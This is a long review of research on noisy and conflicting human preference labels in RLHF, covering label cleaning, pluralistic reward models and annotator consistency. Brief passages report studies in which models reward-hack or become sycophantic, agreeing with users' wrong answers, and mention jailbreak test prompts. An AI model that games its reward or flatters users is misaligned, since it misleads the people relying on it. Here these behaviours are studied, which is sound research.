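
Higher scores are weak evidence that a method has found flipped labels. The two methods that select prompts don't use the labels, yet they raised the score on HH-RLHF to about 6.7 while keeping only 6,000 prompts, less than 4% of its training pairs.

Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. The labels that all six reward models reject are a subset of those that a majority rejects. Removing only the unanimously rejected labels cut the PKU-SafeRLHF score to 3.27, yet removing all the majority-rejected labels raised it to 8.48. The score also moved erratically when Yeh and Li varied how many pairs the reward-gap method removed from that dataset. It was 6.00 at 10%, 6.48 at 20% and 5.88 at 30%. If single training runs vary this much, the small differences in the table mean little.

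### Who scores the cleaned model?

The reward model that scored the answers did not vote on the labels, but it may share preferences with the models that did. If they all slightly favoured longer answers, the committee would reject labels that favour short answers, the policy would learn to write longer ones, and the final score would rise even if the discarded labels had been correct.

Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models. Majority-vote removal still beat no cleaning on all four datasets with one model and on three with the other. This rules out a quirk of a single reward model as the explanation, but not a preference common to reward models of this kind. One of the two new models also belongs to the same family as a committee member.

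They also had GPT-4o compare the cleaned and uncleaned models' answers to 200 prompts from each dataset. The model trained after majority-vote removal won or tied between 65% and 77% of the time. Because ties count in its favour, two equally good models would score above 50% by this measure. People and GPT-4o largely agreed on a sample of 50 comparisons from HH-RLHF.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that without verified labels they cannot measure how many flips a method misses or how many correct labels it discards. They also warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

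### When reversal helped

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, got a better result from reversal. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset and reversed every label with a negative margin. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO on the dataset before and after the reversals. Reversal raised its win rate over the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. They did not test removal, which might have worked better still.

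Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, also found that reversing labels helped on HH-RLHF. They reversed the labels of the pairs with the lowest reward gaps, trained a new reward model and then trained a policy against it. On 100 harmful prompts, this policy beat one trained on the original labels 66 times and lost 10 times. On 100 helpful prompts, each policy won 20 times and they tied 60 times.

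The choice of dataset explains part of the conflict with PrefCleanBench. On HH-RLHF, Yeh and Li also found that reversing the labels rejected by a majority vote improved the score from 6.00 to 7.01. If many of this dataset's labels are simple mistakes, like the one about studying for a test, reversing them recovers useful information that removing them throws away. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a vote against a label may more often reflect a bad pair of answers, or a different balance between helpfulness and safety.

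But the dataset can't be the whole explanation, because the PrefCleanBench method most similar to that of Xu and colleagues, reversal by reward gap, lowered the score on HH-RLHF to 5.25. One important difference is the fine-tuning before DPO. Yeh and Li fine-tuned a new model on the chosen answers in each cleaned dataset, so reversing labels changed what the model imitated as well as what it preferred. Xu and colleagues compared both of their DPO models with the same fine-tuned model. The two experiments also used different base models, training settings and judges, and neither isolates the cause.

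### A consistent dataset can be consistently wrong

Cleaning makes labels more consistent with each other or with a chosen model, but not necessarily more accurate. If 80% of the labels on some pairs mistakenly favour a longer but less accurate answer, a reward model trained on them will flag the 20% that are correct. Removing or reversing the flagged labels leaves the labels on these pairs consistent but all wrong. Reward margins will still increase, as will accuracy on held-out labels cleaned in the same way.

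*RLTHF* tests a method that starts with AI labels, uses a reward model to find doubtful ones and sends those to human annotators. In the main experiments, it reached 89.6% accuracy on HH-RLHF with human labels for only 6% of the data. However, Xu and colleagues measured accuracy against labels that had already been cleaned by reversing those that conflicted with a reward model's scores, and they used the same cleaned labels to simulate the annotators. The cleaning made the labels more predictable, so the 89.6% figure does not show how often the method would match real people's choices.

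Their experiments show that repeated self-cleaning adds little information. Without human labels, five rounds of cleaning and retraining raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%. With some simulated human labels in each round, accuracy reached 87.7%.

Related evidence comes from training without preference labels. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself across different samples or wordings of a prompt. The starting models had been deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but usually increased sycophancy, in this case agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The parallel with data cleaning is loose because these models learned from their own outputs, but in both cases enforcing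 consistency failed to remove a stable error.

A developer can ask the same person again to distinguish a slip from a sincere minority preference. In the first example, the label for B had a 69% chance of being wrong. If the labeller's preference is stable and slips are independent, a second choice of B lowers that chance to 36%, while a switch to A raises it to 90%. Asking someone else reveals less about whether the first person slipped, because most people prefer A either way. Repeating the question protects a firmly held view from being mistaken for a slip, but it does not establish that the labeller is right, and people may change their minds on close calls.

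## Can a reward model represent disagreement instead of averaging it?

Suppose 60% of the labels on a pair favour A over B. This split could arise because 60% of people are certain that A is better and 40% are certain that B is, because everyone prefers A but 40% of the labels were flipped, or because everyone leans slightly towards A and chooses it 60% of the time. The fitted margin is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in all three cases.

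Collecting one label each from more people doesn't show which explanation is correct. Under either explanation, three people labeling the pair have a 72% chance of splitting two to one, and the expected split among a thousand people is 600 to 400. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) notes this limit in a dataset of hateful and offensive posts with three annotators per post. A two-to-one split there could reflect a real difference in standards, or one person misreading the post.

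### Data that would separate the explanations

Asking the same people again helps identify the cause of a 60/40 split. If the split comes from two groups that are certain of their views, everyone repeats their first choice. If it comes from random label flips or hesitation, only 52% do (0.6² + 0.4²). Easy pairs can then distinguish flips from hesitation, since nearly all disagreement on them comes from flips.

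People may remember their first choice, so a developer could instead use different pairs that raise the same issue. Someone who picks the shorter answer ten times in a row probably likes short answers. This method requires a record of who gave each label, which many public datasets omit.

Such records are unlikely to divide annotators cleanly into careful and careless groups. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's judgements varied within a theme. Most annotators' judgements varied less than a random baseline, but their consistency fell along a continuum, with no separate cluster of bad annotators.

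Annotators' stated reasons can also show why they disagree. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not and to explain why. The question of when Malaysia became independent has two defensible answers, because Malaya became independent in 1957 but Malaysia was formed in 1963. If people had to choose one year, one side would appear to be wrong, but their explanations would show that they had different events in mind.

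Three participants judged the answers to each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, more than one answer had the approval of at least two of them. This is weak evidence of shared viewpoints, because participants approved 65% of all answers, and random approval at that rate would have produced the same result on about 80% of prompts. The written reasons are therefore more informative than the count.

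Without annotator identities, even error-free comparisons can't reveal which groups exist. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50, just as it would if people were spread evenly over all six possible rankings. Yet nobody in the first population likes B best, while a third of the second does.

### What a pooled model learns from mixed groups

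*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies choices that depend on "hidden context", meaning anything the reward model doesn't see, such as who the annotator is. It proves that a reward model trained on everyone's labels ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes that every pair appears equally often and that the model can give each answer any score.

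For example, suppose that 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The pooled model ranks B first, although 60% of people prefer A to both B and C. The best Bradley-Terry fit scores B about 0.3 above A, which predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A. Including C in the data moves B above A, even though nobody prefers C to B.

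Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and C's would rise to only 50%, leaving A in first place.

Whether B is a bad choice depends on how much people care, and we can't tell that from their choices. Suppose each person values answers on a scale from 0 to 1. If a 60% majority values A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 1, B has the higher average, 0.94 against 0.60. But if the majority values B at only 0.1 and the minority values it at 0.3, B's average falls to 0.18 while A's stays at 0.60. Both populations can give the same labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons of this kind cannot identify the answer with the highest average value.

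They illustrate the harm with an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. A pooled reward model learns to leave the grants out, which slightly improves the answers for most users and badly harms the few who need the money. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help here but would also give more power to people with extreme views.

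The pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value if opinions about each answer vary independently around that answer's average, with the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. Divisive answers break this condition because opinions about them vary more than opinions about bland ones.

### How far the choice can fall short

In the last example, everyone always chose the answer they valued more. People who hesitate more over close calls reveal something about the strength of their preferences. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much this helps. They assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a margin equal to a constant k times the difference in value between the two answers. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value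 the method achieves.

Suppose k = 5 and there are many possible answers. A fifth of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group chooses A over any other answer 99% of the time. The second group's preference is so weak that it still chooses A 38% of the time. Overall, A wins about half of its comparisons (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38), as does every other answer, even though A's average value is 0.2 and every other answer's is 0.08.

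If each person gives only one comparison, no method can pick out A except by luck. The general limit, which applies when there are many answers, is a distortion of at least

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This is about 1.1 when k is 1, 2.5 when k is 5, and 5 when k is 10. The problem therefore gets worse when people are more decisive, because someone who always picks the answer they prefer reveals nothing about how much they prefer it.

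Standard RLHF can do much worse than this limit when the trained policy has to stay close to the starting model. Suppose, again with k = 5, that 97% of people value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while 3% value B at 1 and the others at 0. A beats C in 3.2% of comparisons and B beats C in 3.6%, so if nearly all the comparisons in the dataset involve C, the reward model scores B slightly above A. If the starting model almost never gives C, the policy in effect has to choose between A and B. Training moves it towards B, even though B's average value is 0.03 and A's is 0.19. A would beat B in about 71% of direct comparisons, but the dataset contains very few of them.

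Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k. They treat DPO as equivalent to RLHF. They also study Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the same distance of the starting model. It does this without fitting a score to each answer. Its distortion never exceeds the formula above, so no other method can guarantee lower distortion from one comparison per person. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much value typical training loses.

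### Separate rewards for people or groups

A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can model people separately. Training a whole network for each person would take far too many labels, so *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a few shared reward functions and gives each annotator a set of weights on them. If one function rewards brevity and another rewards detail, a person who likes short answers might have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Training adjusts the functions and weights together to make the observed labels as likely as possible. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related method, PAL, which represents each person's ideal answer as a point in a shared preference space.

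Separating people in this way can undo the weakening without treating anyone as mistaken. In the earlier example of an 80–20 split, a pooled model learned a margin of 0.57. Two separate models would learn the groups' own margins of 1 and −1, although random flips would still shrink both toward zero.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) finds the groups automatically. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's labels. Each model then trains on its annotators' labels, and the process repeats until the assignments stop changing. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators from two groups with different preferences, and the method sorted all of them correctly within four rounds.

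They also measured how much a single reward model neglects a minority:

| Ratio of majority to minority annotators | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss has happened by the time the majority outnumbers the minority two to one, when the model already predicts the minority's choices no better than chance. This fits how pooling works, since even a modest majority determines which response scores higher on every pair where the groups disagree. However, simulated annotators with two clear-cut tastes are much easier to sort into groups than real people, who may side with one group on length and another on safety. The developer also has to choose the number of groups in advance.

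### A distribution of rewards for each answer

If a dataset has no annotator identities, a reward model can instead predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions. One predicts the mean μ and spread σ of a bell curve, and the other predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores. In the bell-curve version, the probability of preferring A to B is

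Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. When the model trained only on helpfulness labels, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in reward. With only harmlessness labels, they explained 77%. When it trained on both kinds with nothing to mark which was which, differences between the answers explained only 53%. This drop shows that the method can detect a hidden conflict between two sets of instructions.

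But a single choice between two answers can't determine both the mean and the spread. A 60% preference for one answer fits a gap of 0.25 between the means with a combined spread of 1, or a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse labels of each answer's quality, which set the scale.

Zhang and colleagues instead use the strength of preference that annotators reported in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their model treats a difference in reward below 0.5 as a tie, between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and above 1.5 as a significant one. If the average difference between two answers is zero and the spread is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call the pair a tie. With a spread of 2, it predicts that 20% will call it a tie and 45% will report a significant preference for one answer or the other.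 A dataset that recorded only which answer people chose would show an even split in both cases.

They then tested whether each reward model could identify strongly contested pairs. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a contested pair gets a higher disagreement score than an uncontested one, so chance performance is 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
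|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority vote | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Single score, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Bell curve, choices only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Bell curve, strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probabilities for scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model beat the single-score models by about 0.16 AUROC on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. The bell-curve model was only slightly more accurate than chance when trained on choices alone, and much more accurate when also trained on the strength of preferences. An AUROC of 0.65 still means that the model gives the higher disagreement score to the wrong pair about a third of the time. That may be enough to choose pairs for human review, but it is too low to decide automatically which preferences are contested.

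A bell curve also has only one peak, but if one group loves an answer and another hates it, their ratings form two. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows several peaks and finds them more often on examples where people disagree more. Neither shape shows why people disagree, since flipping 40% of the labels on a clear-cut pair also produces two peaks.

### A set of reward functions that matches the split

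In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) represent disagreement with a small set of weighted reward functions. If 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, functions with 60% of the total weight should score A higher, and the rest should score B higher. A set that does this on every pair is pairwise calibrated. The method needs several labels per pair but no annotator identities. It accepts any set that reproduces the observed splits and doesn't try to recover the real groups of annotators, which the labels can't identify.

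A small set of reward functions can come close to matching the real split in people's preferences. If a developer could draw n people at random and use their true reward functions, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4n), so 25 functions would typically come within 10 percentage points of the real split. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number needed grows only in proportion to one over the permitted squared error. But they also show that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of every split.

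They build the set one reward model at a time. The first learns from the observed splits, each later one learns from the errors that remain, and they recalculate the weights after each addition. They tested sets of up to eight Llama 3 8B reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and a dataset scored by models. Two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single reward function on new prompts.

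That comparison favors the set because it treats a single reward function as if it predicted that everybody agrees, which gives a squared error of 0.16 on a 60–40 pair. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model that predicted 60% would have no error. The advantage of a set is that each of its members ranks all the answers consistently, so a developer can train a separate policy on each one instead of a single policy on their average.

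The match also depends on the accuracy of the labels. If everyone prefers A but 40% of labels are flipped, a calibrated set will give 40% of its weight to functions that prefer B, representing labeling errors as disagreement. Having few annotators adds further error. On a pair where the public splits 60 to 40, four annotators will all choose the same answer about 16% of the time.

### Changing whose labels count

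The methods so far don't correct for who the annotators are, and annotators may not resemble the public. If 60% of them prefer A but only 45% of the public does, a perfect model of the annotators will still score A higher, even though most of the public doesn't prefer it. Reweighting their labels to match the public would change the margin from 0.41 to −0.20.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrowed a method for selecting citizens' assemblies. They used PRISM, a dataset that records its annotators' backgrounds, and set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. A lottery then chose panels that met the quotas while giving people from scarce categories as high a chance of selection as possible. In the "hard" version, they ran DPO on the labels of a single panel of 145 people.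 In the "soft" version, they ran it on the labels of all 1,394 annotators, weighting each annotator by their chance of selection.

The evaluation used a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 US adults had helped to write. GPT-5.2 generated 40 questions for each clause, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times. For Llama 3.1 8B, the soft version beat ordinary training on all the labels 52.0% of the time, and the hard version did so 61.8% of the time.

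The gap between these two results is puzzling because Sana and colleagues prove that the soft version's objective equals the average objective over all possible hard panels. If better representation were the whole explanation, the two should have performed about equally well. The hard version used only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. It also had a tenth as many pairs but the same number of training steps, so it trained on each pair about 20 times instead of twice. The researchers retrained it for fewer steps and the models ranked in the same order, but they didn't test other panels. The 52% figure is therefore the safer estimate of what reweighting achieves, although it also includes the effect of no longer giving prolific annotators more weight.

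Representative weighting doesn't represent disagreement by itself. It changes the shares that go into the average, but DPO still learns one preference for everyone.

### Choosing one answer

However well a model represents disagreement, the assistant still has to reply. Suppose that 60% of people value answer A at 1 and B at 0, the other 40% value them the other way round, and everyone values a compromise, C, at 0.5. The best answer then depends on the rule:

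| Rule | Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Sample in proportion | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Protect the worst-off | C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Personalize | A or B, depending on the user | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Personalizing looks best in the table, which assumes that people care only about the answers they receive. That assumption holds for a dispute about length but not for the lock-picking question, where one side objects to what the assistant tells everyone else.

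In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) present a method for learning a policy that takes a user's group membership into account, even when groups overlap. It guarantees every group a distortion no higher than the limit that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison per person and six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and parents. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08. Nash learning, which trains one policy for everyone regardless of group, averaged 1.28 for the worst-served group, which was worse than the 1.12 from an untrained policy that recommended the four coffees equally often.

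In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst-group figures were 1.07 with group membership and 1.36 for Nash learning. Both tests had only a few fixed options, and Brodkey and colleagues chose some of the groups for having preferences that differed from the average.

MaxMin-RLHF aims to protect the worst-off group. At each training step, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the policy on that group's reward model. In a test with two simulated groups, the resulting policy beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. A policy trained on pooled labels at a ratio of ten to one scored 55.1% and 45.1%. The minority's gain therefore didn't lower the majority's score, though each test used only 50 prompts. Comparisons show only how far apart scores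 are within a group, so the developer must assume where zero lies for each group to identify the one with the lowest reward. With many groups, a very small one could also determine the policy for everyone.

Hedging is similar but doesn't need groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution, so an answer does badly if even a small part of the distribution is very low. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Their ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of these prompts. For the version that predicts probabilities for fixed scores, the figure was 32% using the average and 13% using the bottom 1%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%. Hedging suits disagreements in which one side concerns serious harm. On matters of taste, it would favour bland answers over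 ones that some people love.

Halpern and colleagues propose sampling, which means choosing one of their policies at random for each request, in proportion to its weight. This suits creative work, where variety is useful in itself, but it is a poor rule for safety. If 5% of the weight favours giving dangerous instructions, the assistant gives them on one request in 20. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing the user several answers or combining them into one statement, and they accept that a neutral reply or a refusal may be better on highly contested questions.

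When a prompt is unclear, the assistant can also ask what the user wants instead of guessing, but current evaluation methods discourage this. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave clarifying questions an average of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for answers that covered several readings of the prompt. In a small sample of contested prompts from a public benchmark, the reply that asked for clarification lost in five cases out of six. A policy trained on labels from such judges would learn not to ask for clarification.

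### The cost in data, privacy and independence of judgement

Each of these methods needs information that ordinary preference data lacks. Calibrated sets need several labels per pair, and collecting four labels per pair instead of one means a fixed budget covers a quarter as many pairs. Models of individual annotators need many labels from each person. Personalized policies require information about the user at the time of the request, and training a set of separate policies takes more compute and storage than training one.

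Demographic methods also require sensitive data. Sana and colleagues, whose quotas include religion, ethnicity and marital status, warn about privacy and misuse, and describe demographic quotas as imperfect proxies for values. Finding the right people is also difficult, since only 56 of their panel's 145 members were in the part of the dataset collected in the United States. Grouping people by their choices avoids asking for personal details, but a group defined by its answers to religious or political questions may reveal them anyway.

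Personalization also risks repeating users' own views back to them. A reward model trained on a person's choices can't distinguish a preference for short answers from a preference for being told they are right. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward functions small for this reason, so that users choose among a few broad viewpoints instead of receiving one tailored to them. They also prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often while keeping the set nearly calibrated. This excludes extreme views, but it could also exclude a small minority's consistent and reasonable view.

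## Should genuine value conflict be treated as noise?

No amount of checking would remove some contradictions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups), while 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. The privileges had the support of 73% of Malay respondents, but 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. If labels on a pair of answers split 49 to 48, the fitted margin would be about 0.02, and the reward model would give the answers nearly equal scores even though 97% of respondents had taken a side.

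A developer could treat such a split as noise, try to preserve it, check whether the labels express real opinions, or settle the matter without relying on labels. Choosing among these involves the statistical question of whether anyone can tell value conflict from error, and the moral question of whose view should count when the conflict is real.

### Give annotators a rule to apply

A developer who wants an assistant to respond predictably needs labels that agree with each other. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) describe a prescriptive approach, in which annotators apply one view set out in written guidelines, whether or not they share it. In the descriptive approach, annotators give their own opinions, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. A social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive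 labels, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach superior, but argue that a dataset is of little use for either purpose if its creators don't choose between them.

A prescriptive rule gives the flip rate a clear meaning because it determines the correct label for each pair. An annotator who votes against that label out of conviction has therefore made an error, just as one who misclicks has.

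To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave personal opinions. The other two judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one with only a short definition and the other with detailed guidelines.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
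| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Measured by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, people given the short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their opinions. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Asking labellers for the "more helpful" answer, with a sentence or two on what that means, is similar to giving them the short definition, so labels collected that way probably contain a good deal of personal opinion.

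Assuming every post has the same share of labels that go against the majority, the earlier formula for error and disagreement implies that the detailed guidelines cut that share from about 15% to 3%. Treated as flip rates, these shares would limit a fitted margin to about 1.7 and 3.4, respectively. Clear rules can therefore prevent much of the weakening that noise-robust losses are designed to undo.

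Disagreement is also useful when annotators have guidelines to follow, because it means that they misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, information that is normally lost. A developer could then see whether two people with opposite labels used different guidelines or applied the same one differently.

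However, high agreement shows only that annotators followed the rule, and they could follow an unjust rule just as consistently. Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever chooses which view to encode can disregard minorities who have no say in the decision. They also accept that guidelines never cover everything, even at the 300 pages Facebook's moderators were using in 2021.

One policy can give different users different answers, which also weakens the argument that a system needs one policy. That argument applies fully only when people disagree about what the assistant should do for everyone.

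### Keep the disagreement

Human label variation is legitimate disagreement between annotators, as opposed to errors such as misreading the instructions. Many researchers value it because it can improve models. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) argues that developers should preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). Preference data is one of the main ways people's differing values enter a model, and a majority label removes those differences before anyone can examine them.

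A majority can also be less well informed than the people it outvotes. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If most annotators are not Black, a majority vote may treat a rating as correct when speakers of the dialect would reject it.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* looks for this kind of loss in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 950 of the 1,892 posts in the test set. On 405 of the disputed posts (42.6%), they were split only between hateful and offensive. The paper suggests that annotators draw the line between offence and hatred in different places.

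The best evidence for this comes from the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. On these posts, the highlights of pairs who chose different labels overlapped slightly more than those of pairs who chose the same label (0.59 compared with 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1). Some pairs highlighted identical words and still disagreed. They had apparently noticed the same thing and judged it differently, so careless reading is unlikely to explain most of these disagreements.

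The concentration of disagreement at this boundary is weaker evidence of value conflict. "Offensive" lies between "normal" and "hateful", so random labeling errors of one step would also make offensive posts the most disputed. On the other 57% of disputed posts, at least one annotator labeled the post normal. Three labels per post are too few to distinguish value conflict from random error.

The paper also trained three versions of BERT, a small, old language model. One was trained on majority labels, one on the proportion of votes for each label, and one with a separate output for each frequent annotator. All three matched the majority on 80 to 83% of undisputed posts but only 55 to 58% of disputed ones. The paper treats the lower agreement as a failure, but matching the majority is a poor measure of success if the minority's labels are legitimate. The change in confidence is more informative.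 When the models got a hateful-or-offensive post wrong, their average confidence was 71% after training on majority labels and 50% with separate outputs for annotators.

Disagreement also has some structure in larger panels. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked the same 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 mostly borderline prompts from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal people gave lower ones. But someone's background is a poor guide to how they will judge a particular prompt. Personal traits explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when combined with each other, compared with 27% for the content of the prompts.

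Preserving disagreement is difficult mainly because a survey of opinions has no correct answers against which to count errors. Xu and colleagues write that pure error accounts for less than 25% of disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but they use Zhang and colleagues' categories, which left out annotators' own mistakes. A developer who keeps every dissenting label will therefore keep an unknown number of mistakes. Surveying opinion properly is also expensive, since each item needs dozens or hundreds of annotators. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that recruited 641 people but could cover only 15 posts.

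Preserving a disagreement also doesn't settle what the assistant should do. Xu and colleagues accept that some situations require a single decision, and suggest following courts, which issue the majority's ruling and publish the dissent. The dissent doesn't change the outcome of the case, but later courts can use its reasoning to reconsider the ruling.

### Check whether there is a preference at all

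A label may not express a view of any kind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, base this argument on six decades of survey research. In 1964, for example, Converse found only a weak correlation between people's answers to the same political questions at different times. Many respondents seem to have had no opinion, and people in that position often answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types:

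| Type | What the annotator does | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference, because the task requires an answer | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misunderstands the task or does not read the answer | Fix the task or screen annotators |
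| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, perhaps not fully settled | Train on it and represent disagreement |

They propose four tests of a person's consistency: repeating a question later, rewording it, changing the order of the answers, and comparing the person's judgements on different items that involve the same value. None of these detects when two people interpret the same word differently but each does so consistently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both can pass every test, and the remedy for their disagreement is clearer instructions.

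Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, in which annotators scored chatbots' answers. They found 44 cases where the same person gave identical answers from the same model scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

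These numbers do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also classified the cases largely by asking whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes, as did seven of the eight factual cases, but none of the four value-laden cases did. PRISM therefore shows that some people score small talk erratically, but it provides no example of someone without an opinion on a contested moral question, the kind of question where Ghafouri and colleagues think the problem matters most.

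One test of rewording used seven pairs of similar prompts from PluriHarms. Three of the pairs made the same request in different words, and for these, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm and an almost identical request 0. The gap might reflect a constructed preference, but the annotator may not have understood the technical language in one of the prompts.

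In each of the other four pairs, the researchers expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful, but 8% of ratings went the other way by more than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues read these reversals as probable non-attitudes, but some could be reasonable. In one pair, both prompts asked which household items people misuse to injure themselves, and one added that the user wanted to avoid the risks. The researchers expected this version to seem less harmful, but one annotator rated it 45 and the plain version 0. Someone who suspects that the stated reason is a pretext could defend those ratings.

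### What happens when a developer filters out inconsistent people

Inconsistency does not prove that somebody lacks a preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who prefers A by a margin of 1 repeats their choice only 61% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can usefully learn.

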